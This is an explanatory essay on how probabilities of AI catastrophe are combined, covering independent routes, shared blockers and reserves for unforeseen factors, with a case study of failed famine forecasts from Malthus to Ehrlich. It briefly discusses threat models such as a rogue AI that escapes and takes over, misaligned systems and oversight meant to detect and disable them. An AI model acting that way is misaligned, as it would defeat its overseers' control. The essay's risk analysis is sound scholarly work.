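# Holding back probability for unforeseen factors in estimates of AI catastrophe

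## Estimates built from many routes, and what one shared blocker does to them

Researchers, philosophers and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, nicknamed "P(doom)". Most of them define catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their estimates run from close to zero to above 90%. Forecasters have no record of earlier civilisations that built powerful AI, so they cannot count how many survived, and much of the disagreement comes from how people combine smaller judgements into an estimate.

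An estimate of the chance of disaster can combine conditions in two basic ways, and *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines both. In a conjunctive estimate, several conditions must all hold for disaster to follow, so disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI is conjunctive and has six conditions. In a disjunctive estimate, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Nate Soares, who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, reasons this way. Both are simplifications, since a real disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

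Disjunctive estimates, which combine many possible routes to catastrophe, tend to be high. Critics often object that earlier forecasters of doom, especially of famine, also had many reasons for confidence, but something they hadn't considered proved them wrong. They argue that anyone forecasting AI catastrophe should therefore reserve some probability for unforeseen factors. Judging this objection requires first understanding why the estimates are high.

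### How modest routes make a large total

Some authors think AI catastrophe has the disjunctive form because the routes to it start from different causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates malicious use, races between competing developers, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the rest, and any one of them could be enough for disaster, which is the main point of Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*.

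Give the routes probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn. The easiest way to find the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is to work out the chance that none does and subtract it from one. The first route comes to nothing with probability 1 − p1, the second with probability 1 − p2, and so on down the list. If the routes are independent, meaning that the fate of one tells you nothing about the fate of another, these numbers multiply:

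P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 40% chance of causing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 92%, even though each route alone probably won't cause it. With ten such routes, the chance passes 99%.

The formula's result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If either all five lead to catastrophe or none does, the total is 40%, the same as for one route alone. If they tend to exclude one another, the total can be as high as 100%. So five routes at 40% each can give any total from 40% to 100%, depending on how the routes are related.

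Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability of catastrophe when safeguards tend to fail together, and overstates it when routes to catastrophe do.

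The routes to AI catastrophe are almost certainly related. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts the dangers into autonomous misalignment (a system whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended), human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and does not treat the four as independent or mutually exclusive. Competition may weaken safeguards, organisational failures may give a system too much access, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. Links like these make the routes rise and fall together, in which case the formula, given the same five numbers, returns too high a total, though nobody knows by how much. The paper gives no combined probability because that would require an explicit account of the overlaps.

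### Small errors, repeated

Besides the assumption of independence, a second weak point is the size of each p, because small errors in the same direction across many routes produce a large error in the total. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%. The true total is about 18%, but a forecaster who gives each route 4% gets about 56%. For an event with no track record, hardly anyone could defend 1% against 4%.

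This mistake is called "reverse multiple-stage" because it mirrors the better-known multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into a long chain of necessary steps, sets the probability of each a little too low, and multiplies them into a tiny number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe, described both errors in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question he set up on Manifold, a site where users bet on outcomes. It asked what the reason would be if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) turned out well, and he supplied fifteen possible stories. He warned readers not to be impressed by the fifteen, because people assign more probability to a possibility when it is split into many subcategories and the alternative is left whole, and because each added story is another chance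 to misjudge how plausible a story is.

He aimed this at lists of happy endings, but it applies equally to lists of unhappy ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a single route a 40% chance, then splits it into two independent variants. To be consistent, each variant should get about 23%. If the forecaster instead judges the variants afresh and gives each a reasonable-sounding 30%, the route's total rises to 51% without the forecaster having learned anything about AI. Sotala's chapter shows how easy the splitting is. It covers different degrees of strategic advantage an AI might gain, different moments it might turn on humanity, different ways it might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and different numbers of AIs. He had a good reason for covering so many. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes the field as fixated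 on one storyline, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. The variety in the chapter shows that disaster doesn't depend on any single plot coming true, but it gives much weaker grounds for treating each variant as an independent chance of disaster.

A disjunctive argument is still valid in form. If each route's probability is right and the routes are independent, the combined probability is 92%.

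### Blockers

A blocker is a fact or event that closes a route, and many blockers close only one. For instance, tight control over who may use the most dangerous systems might end the risk from terrorists without changing the risk from the race between companies. Such a blocker lowers a disjunctive total only slightly. Ruling out one of the five routes entirely reduces the estimate from 92% to 87%.

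A shared blocker, also called a common-mode defeater in the literature, closes every route to catastrophe at once. Forecasters can name several for AI, and *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, bases its whole analysis on them.

AI progress might halt at what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds a system powerful enough to threaten humanity. This rules out both a terrorist group with a powerful AI and a rogue AI acting for itself. A halt that ruled out only the rogue AI would not be a shared blocker, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The halt must also last, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years, and a halt of some decades would only delay such a system.

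Aligning AI systems, or giving them goals compatible with human survival, might prove easy. Whether this would block every route to catastrophe depends on what alignment means. An obedient system that works as its makers intended would still serve a malicious user. *AI Survival Stories* uses a stronger definition, in which the systems' own goals prevent them from destroying humanity. That seems to hold even if a terrorist orders them to do it.

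Governments might also agree to ban further AI development and enforce the ban. The paper describes options ranging from a ban on research beyond current systems to a ban on all machine learning, enforced by treaty, by a taboo like the one on human cloning, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. It describes such an agreement as doubtful, because every participant would have to give up something it wants while trusting its rivals to do the same.

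Now the example also includes a 20% chance of a shared blocker that would stop all five routes. The routes still give a combined probability of 92% when the blocker is absent, so the estimate falls to 0.8 × 92%, or about 74%.

More importantly, the blocker caps the total at 80%, however many routes are added, because it closes all of them in 20% of cases. Without it, each new route pushed the total closer to 100%. A forecaster at 74% can therefore add at most six points by finding new ways for AI to kill everyone, while raising the blocker's probability from 20% to 30% would lower her estimate by nine.

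| Independent routes at 40% each | No shared blocker | Listed blocker, 20% | Listed blocker, 20%, and unlisted blocker, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% | 63% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% (just under) | 68% (just under) |
| No limit on number | 100% | 80% | 68% |

The ceiling disappears if the blocker leaves even one route open. Suppose easy alignment, at 20%, closes four of the five routes but not misuse. The estimate then drops to 82% instead of 74%, and adding more kinds of misuse can raise it again. So when someone proposes a shared blocker, it is worth checking whether it closes every route.

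The subtraction also goes wrong if the forecaster counts the blocker twice. The 40% has to be the chance of each route if the blocker does not come. If she had already allowed for a technical halt when she settled on 40%, each route must have a 50% chance without the blocker (0.8 × 50% = 40%). Five such routes together give a 97% chance of catastrophe without the blocker, and allowing for the blocker once brings that to about 78% (0.8 × 97%).

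*AI Survival Stories* avoids the double counting by estimating each layer's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, so it asks how likely a ban is to fail if the technical plateau already has. It adds a fourth layer, oversight, meaning that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, and humanity survives if any of the four layers holds. (Survival here rules out extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but is compatible with AI systems holding political power.) If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% per layer it is about 66%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. The model uses only the bottom line of the table. It lists no routes and assumes that humanity is lost if every layer fails, so the whole result depends on the blockers. An optimist and a pessimist whose chances of success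 for each layer differ ninefold will therefore get chances of destruction that differ more than six-thousandfold.

### What nobody has listed

Cappelen and colleagues say readers could add a layer for "other survival stories", though they see no obvious reason why it would rescue the most optimistic view. That layer represents an unlisted blocker, a shared blocker that the forecaster did not name when making the estimate. If it has a probability of 15%, independent of the listed blocker, the estimate in the example falls from 74% to about 63%, and its ceiling becomes 68%.

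Forecasters can describe an unlisted blocker only by its effect, which is to close every route. Once a forecaster names a blocker, she can investigate it and give it its own probability, and it joins the list. Yudkowsky's question on Manifold has an option of this kind, for something wonderful that none of the other options describes well. Traders in one undated copy gave it 8%, as a share of the good outcomes and not of all outcomes. Someone who expects a technical plateau can point to shortages of training data or the limits of current architectures, but someone who expects an unlisted blocker has no mechanism to point to and must rely on other evidence, most naturally how often unforeseen blockers have turned up before.

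An unforeseen factor that blocks one route is easy to imagine, but it lowers the total only from 92% to 87%. To do what the critics want, it has to block all five routes, including those whose causes have little in common, and it has to occur in cases where no listed blocker does. The estimate is 74% with only the listed blocker counted. Adding the unlisted one lowers it to 63% if the two are independent, to 60% if they never occur together, and not at all if the unlisted one occurs only alongside the listed one.

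A forecaster can overlook factors that cause a catastrophe as well as factors that prevent one. An unlisted accelerant is a factor the forecaster did not name that brings about a catastrophe the listed routes would not have produced. It is as hard to describe in advance as an unlisted blocker, for the same reason. A reserve is probability taken from the listed possibilities and held for unlisted ones, and whoever proposes one has to decide how to divide it between blockers and accelerants. The example gave the whole 15% to a blocker, so the estimate could only go down. Critics of high estimates usually make the same choice, often without saying so. But if ignorance is a reason to lower an estimate, it may equally be a reason to raise it. Whether the critics' choice is justified is therefore a separate question from whether factors that nobody can name should lower an estimate at all.

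## Famine forecasts from Malthus to The Population Bomb, and what undid them

Critics of the famine forecasts claim that the forecasters expected a disaster that never came, and that they had left out whatever prevented it. The argument for holding probability in reserve depends on the second claim, which is fairly easy to check because the forecasters published their reasoning along with their conclusions.

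### Malthus set no date

The story usually begins with Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman. His *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) rests on two rates of growth. Population, when nothing checks it, grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period. Food grows arithmetically at best, with the same amount added in every period. Malthus took a doubling time of 25 years from the United States, where land was plentiful. For food he made what he thought was a generous allowance: Britain might double its harvest in the first 25 years, then add that same amount again every 25 years. If the country starts with 7 million people and just enough for them to eat, then after t years

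people = 7 × 2^(t/25) million

people the harvest can feed = 7 × (1 + t/25) million

In Malthus's example, the population reaches 14 million after 25 years, and there is enough food for all of them. After 50 years there are 28 million people and food for 21 million. After a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million, which leaves 77 million with nothing to eat.

Malthus did not forecast those 77 million deaths. Population can never outgrow the food supply by that much, because people without food would die before the gap grew that large. He was writing about what keeps population within the food supply, which in 1798 he classed entirely as misery, such as hunger and disease, or vice. He expected the condition of the poor to oscillate. When food is plentiful, labourers marry early and have more children. The extra workers push wages down and food prices up, hardship discourages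 marriage, and farmers hire the cheap labour to work more land until food is plentiful again.

Malthus was arguing against writers who believed that society could improve without limit. One of them, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought that population might one day exceed the food supply, but only in the very distant future. Malthus replied that this had happened long ago and that the pressure had never let up. He gave no date for a coming famine, so he can't be faulted for a missed one. His argument would be refuted by a lasting improvement in how ordinary people live while their numbers grow, and that did happen. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million at its first census, in 1801, to about 37 million in 1901, and people ate better. The world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion since his time.

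From 1803, Malthus recognized lower fertility as a way to limit population growth without misery or vice, though he doubted that most people would manage it. He published a much longer edition of the *Essay* that year, after four years of collecting evidence, according to a 1966 foreword to the first edition. The new edition allowed for "moral restraint", by which he meant putting off marriage until one could support a family, and abstaining from sex in the meantime. He knew about contraception too, but classed it as vice. British couples began having far fewer children in the 1870s, largely by limiting births within marriage, which was the method he condemned.

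Malthus did not account for advances in chemistry. Nobody in 1798 knew that plants need nitrogen from the soil, so he could hardly have foreseen factories that make fertiliser from air. Those factories are a real example of an unforeseen factor undoing a forecast, although Malthus was predicting permanent poverty rather than an approaching catastrophe.

### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

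Sir William Crookes, an English chemist and physicist, did give a date for famine. In his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), he warned of a wheat shortage. The Spectator reported that September that he counted 516.5 million bread-eaters in the world and expected a wheat famine "in another thirty years or so". His book *The Wheat Problem*, which followed, put the date at 1931. According to a review in Nature, he reasoned that the number of wheat-eaters had grown from about 370 million in 1870 and would reach roughly 750 million by 1931 at that pace, while the land fit for wheat was limited by the soil and by the need to grow other things.

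Crookes had also worked out how to prevent the shortage. Wheat land yielded an average of 12.7 bushels an acre, and he believed that nitrates could more than double this. But farmers got their nitrate mainly from deposits in Chile, which would run out. Air is mostly nitrogen, in a form that wheat cannot use, so he called on chemists to find a way to "fix" it into compounds that plants can absorb. This appeal was the point of the speech, which predicted a shortage if the chemists failed.

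A Norwegian plant was fixing nitrogen with electric arcs by 1905. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia by forcing nitrogen and hydrogen together at high pressure over a catalyst, and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process that began running in 1913. The answer to Crookes's problem therefore already existed when his book reached its third edition in 1917.

New farmland, rather than factory-made fertiliser, proved Crookes wrong about 1931. The world had so much wheat that year that its price had collapsed, and most of the extra grain came from new land in places such as the Canadian prairies, Argentina and Australia. American wheat yields were no higher in the 1930s, when drought was severe, than in the 1890s, and factory-made fertiliser did not transform the world's grain harvest until after the Second World War. As The Spectator noted, Crookes had considered and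 dismissed both greater production in Britain and greater supply from the United States, Russia, Canada and Australia. The extra supply he had dismissed prevented the shortage he forecast for 1931, and the fertiliser he had championed helped to feed later generations.

### The Paddocks and Ehrlich

After the Second World War, medicine reduced deaths in poor countries much faster than births fell, and forecasts of famine returned. In 1967 William Paddock, a plant scientist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!*. They started from a calculation by the US Department of Agriculture, which expected that in 1984 poor countries, which depended on grain the United States gave away or sold cheaply, would need more than America could spare. According to a radio programme archived by LLILAS Benson, the Latin American collection at the University of Texas, the Paddocks assumed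 slightly faster population growth, which brought the date forward to 1975.

A slight change could move the date by nine years because forecasts of this kind predict when two growing quantities will meet, which depends on the small difference between their growth rates. If needs are 16% below supply and grow one percentage point a year faster, they catch up in about seventeen years. If they grow two points faster, they catch up in under nine. Modestly faster growth in harvests can postpone the date by decades or mean that needs never catch up.

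The Paddocks wanted the United States to prepare by sorting hungry nations as army doctors sort the wounded. The World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review of the book, lists India, Haiti and Egypt among the countries the Paddocks would have abandoned as hopeless, and Libya and Gambia among those that could manage without help.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, thought there was "no rational choice" except some form of this plan. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He expected the next nine years to settle the matter.

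Ehrlich's argument in *The Population Bomb* started from doubling times. The world's population had taken about 80 years to double from one billion to two billion, and it was now doubling about every 37 years. In most poor countries the figure was between 20 and 35 years, so food, housing, power and transport would have to double in that time just to maintain living standards. Food production was already failing to keep up. In 1966 the world's population rose by some 70 million without a matching rise in food, which left each person with 2% less to eat. Only ten countries grew more food than they consumed. The United States sent India a quarter of its wheat crop that year, and its giant surpluses were gone.

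Ehrlich described three ways in which overpopulation might raise the death rate, through famine, epidemic disease or war, and he also feared ecological collapse. He wrote that a "super flu" might kill 500 million people. He included three fictional scenarios, one of which had China setting off nuclear devices near the American coast, and told readers that these were possibilities, not predictions. Like many forecasts about AI, his was disjunctive, in that it gave several distinct ways for population growth to end in mass death.

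### What happened in the 1970s

For a few years the forecasts looked right. In 1972 the weather was bad across much of the world, and food output fell for the first time in twenty years, with cereals down by 33 million tons, according to Biswas and Biswas's *World Food Conference: A Perspective*. The United Nations held the conference in Rome in November 1974 to deal with the crisis. Time's *What to Do* reported that death rates were rising in parts of Central America, in ten countries south of the Sahara and in some rural areas of India.

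Drought did bring famine to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and to Ethiopia. Estimates of deaths in Bangladesh's 1974 famine run from an official 26,000 to more than a million, and Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge later in the decade. These famines fit the Paddocks' and Ehrlich's account poorly, because they came from local drought, war, poverty and government policy while the world had enough grain overall. Garcia (1981), in *Nature Pleads Not Guilty*, wrote that drought triggered the catastrophe in the Sahel, but that malnutrition and an exploitative social system had left the poor excessively vulnerable to it.

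Estimates of famine deaths by decade are rough, but the orders of magnitude are fairly clear. Famines killed well over ten million people in the 1920s and again in the 1940s, and China's famine of 1959 to 1961 probably killed about thirty million. Famines killed around three or four million people in the 1970s and perhaps one or two million in each of the next two decades. Ehrlich had expected hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s, which was too high by a factor of fifty or more.

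India, the country the Paddocks would have abandoned, is the clearest test. Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to feed itself by 1971, if ever. He quoted the analyst Louis Bean, who thought India's grain harvest had reached its maximum at 93 to 95 million tons and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71. Wheat grew fastest. According to The Wire, the wheat crop was 16.5 million tonnes in 1968, 45% more than the year before, and rose to 20 million in 1970 and 32 million in 1980. India's grain imports fell from about ten million tonnes in 1966 to about two million in 1971. Imports rose again after the drought of 1972, and many Indians remained badly undernourished, but the predicted mass starvation did not come.

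Ehrlich compared his proposals to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would still be better fed and better housed thanks to the effort. But he had also written that if India was one of the hopeless countries, it should receive no more food. Had the American government followed that advice, Indians would have suffered because of his mistake.

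Forty years later he and his wife Anne argued in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been in 1968. In a passage that the Environment & Society Portal reproduces, they credited the book with introducing millions of people to the Earth's finite capacity to sustain civilisation, and called it a useful lens "despite its flaws". The claim that this capacity is finite includes no date, so the events of the 1970s could not refute it, and it is much weaker than the claim on the book's first page.

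Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb* reports that in 2009 Ehrlich supported the stronger claim by putting deaths from hunger since the book came out at 200 to 300 million. Over those four decades, that is five to seven million a year. His own minimum for 1968 was three and a half million a year, so the annual toll had at most about doubled, while the population had nearly doubled too. According to the same article, the world's death rate, which he had said must rise, fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90.

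### How harvests outgrew population

Economists and demographers can explain reasonably well why the forecasts for the 1970s failed. The explanation begins with nitrogen, which Crookes had warned would run short. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and they can absorb it only in compounds such as ammonium and nitrate. Before Haber, farmers depended on manure, on mined deposits, and on crops such as beans and clover, whose roots house nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Factories using Haber's process removed that limit. Farmers worldwide spread about ten million tonnes of manufactured nitrogen a year around 1960 and nearly eighty million by 1990. By most estimates, this fertiliser now feeds between 40% and 50% of humanity.

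Traditional wheat could not make full use of fertiliser. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug ran into this problem in Mexico, where he had been breeding wheat to resist a fungus called stem rust. Farming Portal's *Do We Need Another Green Revolution?* reports that the tall, slender local plants produced more grain when fertilised, but became top-heavy and fell over. Borlaug crossed his rust-resistant wheat with a dwarf variety from Japan. The offspring had short stems that could hold up a heavy head of grain, and they put more of their growth into grain and less into straw. They also grew well in many climates. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice.

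Short-stemmed wheat can take heavy doses of fertiliser that would make tall wheat fall over, but without fertiliser it yields little more than the older kinds. Together with irrigation, short stems and fertiliser raised yields quickly, a change known as the Green Revolution. The world's average wheat yield rose from about 1.1 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to 2.6 in 1990 and 3.5 in 2020, and the average rice yield rose from 1.9 to 3.5 to 4.6 over the same years. The area planted with wheat hardly changed, so nearly all of the extra wheat came from higher yields.

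Trade and food aid gave the new seeds time to spread. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes* describes massive American food shipments to India in a period, from the mid-1950s to about 1970, when a famine like Bengal's in 1943 several times seemed a real possibility. Aid on that scale could not have continued for long, as the Paddocks and Ehrlich both argued, but it only had to last until the new wheat came in.

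Fertility fell further than almost anyone expected in 1968. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports a drop from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 by 2008. Those numbers fit developing countries better than the whole world, where the average was already below 5 in 1972. Ehrlich attributed the decline to schooling, especially of women, and to new jobs for women, easier access to contraception and the rising cost of large families.

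Falling fertility did almost nothing to undo Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s. His doubling time of 37 years implied that the world's population would grow from roughly 3.55 billion in 1968 to about 4.3 billion by 1978, and it did. He was nearly right about the longer run too. The same rate implied seven billion people in 2005, and the world reached that number in late 2011. Population grew almost as fast as he had warned, and he was wrong because the food supply grew too.

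David Lam, an economist at the University of Michigan, has a similar emphasis. In *How the World Survived the Population Bomb*, Lam (2011) found that food production had grown faster than population in every decade since the 1960s, through the fastest population growth in history. The university's summary of his argument lists food production, urbanisation and education as the factors that mitigated the "bomb". Urbanisation and education take a generation or more to work, partly by leading parents to have fewer children, so they help explain why population growth has slowed since, but much less why India did not starve in 1975. Africa has gained least. In a newspaper article the same year, Lam wrote that food production per person south of the Sahara had been rising since the 1980s, "albeit slowly".

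### What the forecasters had on their lists

Crookes himself proposed the remedy that did most to prevent the famine he forecast, so it was not unforeseen in his case. The Paddocks and Ehrlich are a harder test of the claim that nobody foresaw what would prevent famine, because they said no remedy would come in time.

The Paddocks knew about Borlaug's wheat and judged it inadequate, according to a review on The PorPor Books Blog. The 1968 review reports that they also granted that poor countries could grow more food and have fewer children, but did not believe either would happen soon enough. Ehrlich quotes William Paddock's worry that India was planting Mexican wheat over huge areas after very little testing. Paddock wondered what "unknown pathogens" might attack it when the weather was right. He allowed for unforeseen factors, but only ones that would make things worse.

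Ehrlich spent a whole chapter on possible remedies. He rejected farming new land, because most unfarmed land is unfarmed for good reason. He also rejected desalinated water, which on the industry's most optimistic forecast would cover a thirtieth of America's water needs in 1984, and farming the sea, which nobody knew how to do. He thought protein grown on petroleum was promising but years away. Of the current programmes, he wrote, the new varieties of wheat and rice had the highest potential for reducing the coming famines. He reported that they could at least double yields under proper conditions, and that farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres of them in 1967–68, an area that might double the next year.

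He then gave reasons to doubt it. The new seeds needed irrigation, credit and fertiliser that many farmers lacked, and nobody knew how well they would resist pests in the field. It would be a few years before anyone could estimate their long-term value, and until then he thought it wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates. In any case, he wrote, better harvests could only delay disaster unless population control succeeded. Each of these doubts was reasonable, but none justified his claim that famine was certain in the 1970s.

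Ehrlich had also considered falling birth rates. He explained why families in industrial countries had become smaller, then pointed out that about 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children of their own. His last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", allows that technology, a change in human behaviour, or "a totally unanticipated miracle" might save the day, though he found this highly unlikely. He had therefore allowed for an unforeseen factor, but what actually saved the day was something he had discussed a hundred pages earlier.

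The table below sets out the factors behind each failure. A factor counts as prompted if the warning itself helped to bring it about.

| Forecast and factor | Listed? | Weight the forecaster gave it | Shared across routes? | Prompted by the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus: fewer births | Yes: moral restraint from 1803, contraception as a vice | Low | Yes | Slightly; later campaigners for contraception took his name |
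| Malthus: manufactured fertiliser and scientific breeding | No | None | No; hunger only | No |
| Crookes: nitrogen fixation | Yes, as the remedy | High, if chemists took up the problem | Yes; he described only one route | Partly; industry and armies wanted nitrates too |
| Crookes: new wheat land and imports | Yes | Dismissed | Yes; one route | Hardly; farmers followed railways and prices |
| Paddocks: new seeds and fertiliser | Yes | Judged inadequate | Yes; one route | No; the breeding began in the 1940s |
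| Ehrlich: new seeds and fertiliser | Yes | Highest of the food programmes, still too little and too late | No; famine only | No; farmers were already planting the seeds |
| Paddocks and Ehrlich: food aid | Yes | Surpluses gone or soon to go | No for Ehrlich; famine only | Partly |
| Paddocks and Ehrlich: fewer births | Yes | Too slow; Ehrlich doubted that voluntary methods would work | Yes | Partly; some governments had started earlier |
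| Ehrlich: growth of cities and schooling | Not as a blocker; he counted crowded cities as a burden | None | Largely, through fewer births | No |

The three forecasts that gave dates had listed all the factors that kept people fed past those dates. Most of the factors that critics call unforeseen were listed but given too little weight, and the usual mistake was about how quickly they would take effect. The Paddocks and Ehrlich agreed that new seeds and smaller families could help, but thought they would come too late. Raymond Ewell, an expert whom Ehrlich quotes on India, thought the country might be able to feed another 200 million people by 1990, but not by 1980.

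Two rows fit the critics' story better. Malthus, who gave no date, did omit manufactured fertiliser. Cities and schooling come close to being an omission in Ehrlich, although they worked too slowly to decide what happened in the 1970s. A critic could also argue that the new seeds were in effect unlisted, since nobody had foreseen how fast they would spread. But by that standard any blocker that turns out stronger than expected counts as unlisted, and the remedy is then to give listed blockers more weight or a wider range of outcomes.

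The two corrections can differ greatly in size. Suppose someone in 1968 gave the new seeds a 5% chance of arriving in time, and so put the chance of mass famine at 95%. Holding back 15% for an unlisted factor that would prevent famine independently of the seeds would have lowered that estimate to about 81%. Raising the seeds' chance to 50%, with no reserve, would have lowered the famine estimate to 50%.

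The last two columns matter for applying this history to other forecasts. The new seeds did the most to prevent the famines forecast in the 1960s, but famine was only one of Ehrlich's routes to disaster. The seeds did not make an influenza pandemic less likely, and they affected the risk of nuclear war only so far as hunger might cause one. Both disasters remained possible but did not happen in the years he was writing about. Ehrlich traced every route to overpopulation, so fewer births would have reduced the risk of each, but births fell too late to matter by his deadline. Only some of the developments that averted the forecast disasters owed anything to the warnings. Crookes helped make nitrogen fixation a famous problem, whereas Borlaug had begun his work in Mexico more than twenty years before the Paddocks and Ehrlich published.

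## Whether failed forecasts of doom count against forecasts of AI catastrophe

The famine forecasters failed mainly because they underrated remedies they already knew about. Critics of AI forecasts usually draw the broader lesson that confident predictions of doom turn out false, whatever their subject. Some conclude that AI catastrophe won't happen, and others only that people should need strong evidence to believe it will.

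### A strong argument and a weaker one

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) draws the first conclusion. The newsletter collects old fears of new technology, and it published this essay in the week Yudkowsky wrote in Time that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The essay sets his words beside Ehrlich's. Its argument comes down to four steps:

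1. Ehrlich confidently forecast mass death, many clever people believed him, and he was wrong.
2. Yudkowsky's forecast resembles Ehrlich's in its certainty, its fatalism and the sort of people it persuades.
3. Evolution has disposed people to see doom that isn't coming, so forecasts like these tend to be false whatever their subject.
4. Therefore Yudkowsky's forecast is false too.

The argument depends on the third step. A resemblance between two forecasters matters only if forecasts with the shared features usually fail, and Ehrlich's failure alone can't show that they do. The essay also makes points about AI itself, for example that computers mastered chess because it is a bounded game that a program can play against itself millions of times, which is not true of the real world. If those points are right, they count against Yudkowsky regardless of Ehrlich's record.

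Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, draws the second conclusion. He describes a series of technologies that people expected to destroy civilisation, beginning with the new weapons of the First World War and continuing through nuclear bombs, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. For a century, much of the Western public has expected one technology after another to destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here.
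2. Each time, intellectuals showed that disaster was possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers jumped to the claim that it was close.
3. Stories of technological doom find an eager audience whether or not they are true.
4. Therefore widespread belief in such a forecast, even among prestigious people, is weak evidence for it, and readers should hold out for a complete argument.

This does not settle how likely AI catastrophe is. Landau-Taylor says that people should evaluate each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time. His argument should matter much more to someone who worries about AI because many clever people do than to someone who has worked through the reasons.

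*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, November 2026) groups *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to project environmental collapse, and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. But Recht also calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending trillions of dollars to build the systems in them. This makes them very different from Ehrlich's 1968 forecasts, since nobody was trying to cause the famines he predicted.

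### Who picked the examples

Failed warnings make good stories, and people keep retelling them. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, revived a 66-year-old forecast about overpopulation for Popular Science a month before the date arrived. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) repeated his remark that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. People seldom retell warnings that came true, because they remember the disaster instead. Few people now know of Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued in 1898 that a war between the great powers would become an entrenched stalemate and end in hunger and revolution, and who was right about much of it.

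Readers can't tell how often warnings fail from a list that includes only failures. If 90 of 100 serious warnings were false, a collector could easily list 20 failures, but the collector could produce the same list if only 30 were false.

Scott Alexander made this objection in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in reply to people who argued that AI would be safe because earlier generations had feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He called their argument the "coffeepocalypse". He listed dangers that people had worried about too little, among them tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. He wrote that anyone who wants to treat past panics as a guide must first show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. He suspected that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

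Alexander also argued that a single example is weak evidence when someone chose it to support a conclusion. Suppose someone is looking for reasons to think Russia will win a war and reports that Russia has good tanks. If war has a hundred important aspects, you have learned only that Russia is ahead in at least one, which you would have guessed anyway. The report would be a little evidence if the person had picked tanks at random. Alexander admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. Like the coffee story, this is a single example chosen because it suited the argument.

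Some writers have gone further and defended the old warnings. In "The Doomers Were Right" (2025), the blogger algon33 went through the standard examples of silly fears and found truth in most of them. Coffee houses did breed revolutions, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. The blogger concedes that these changes also brought benefits, and thinks the benefits outweighed the harm.

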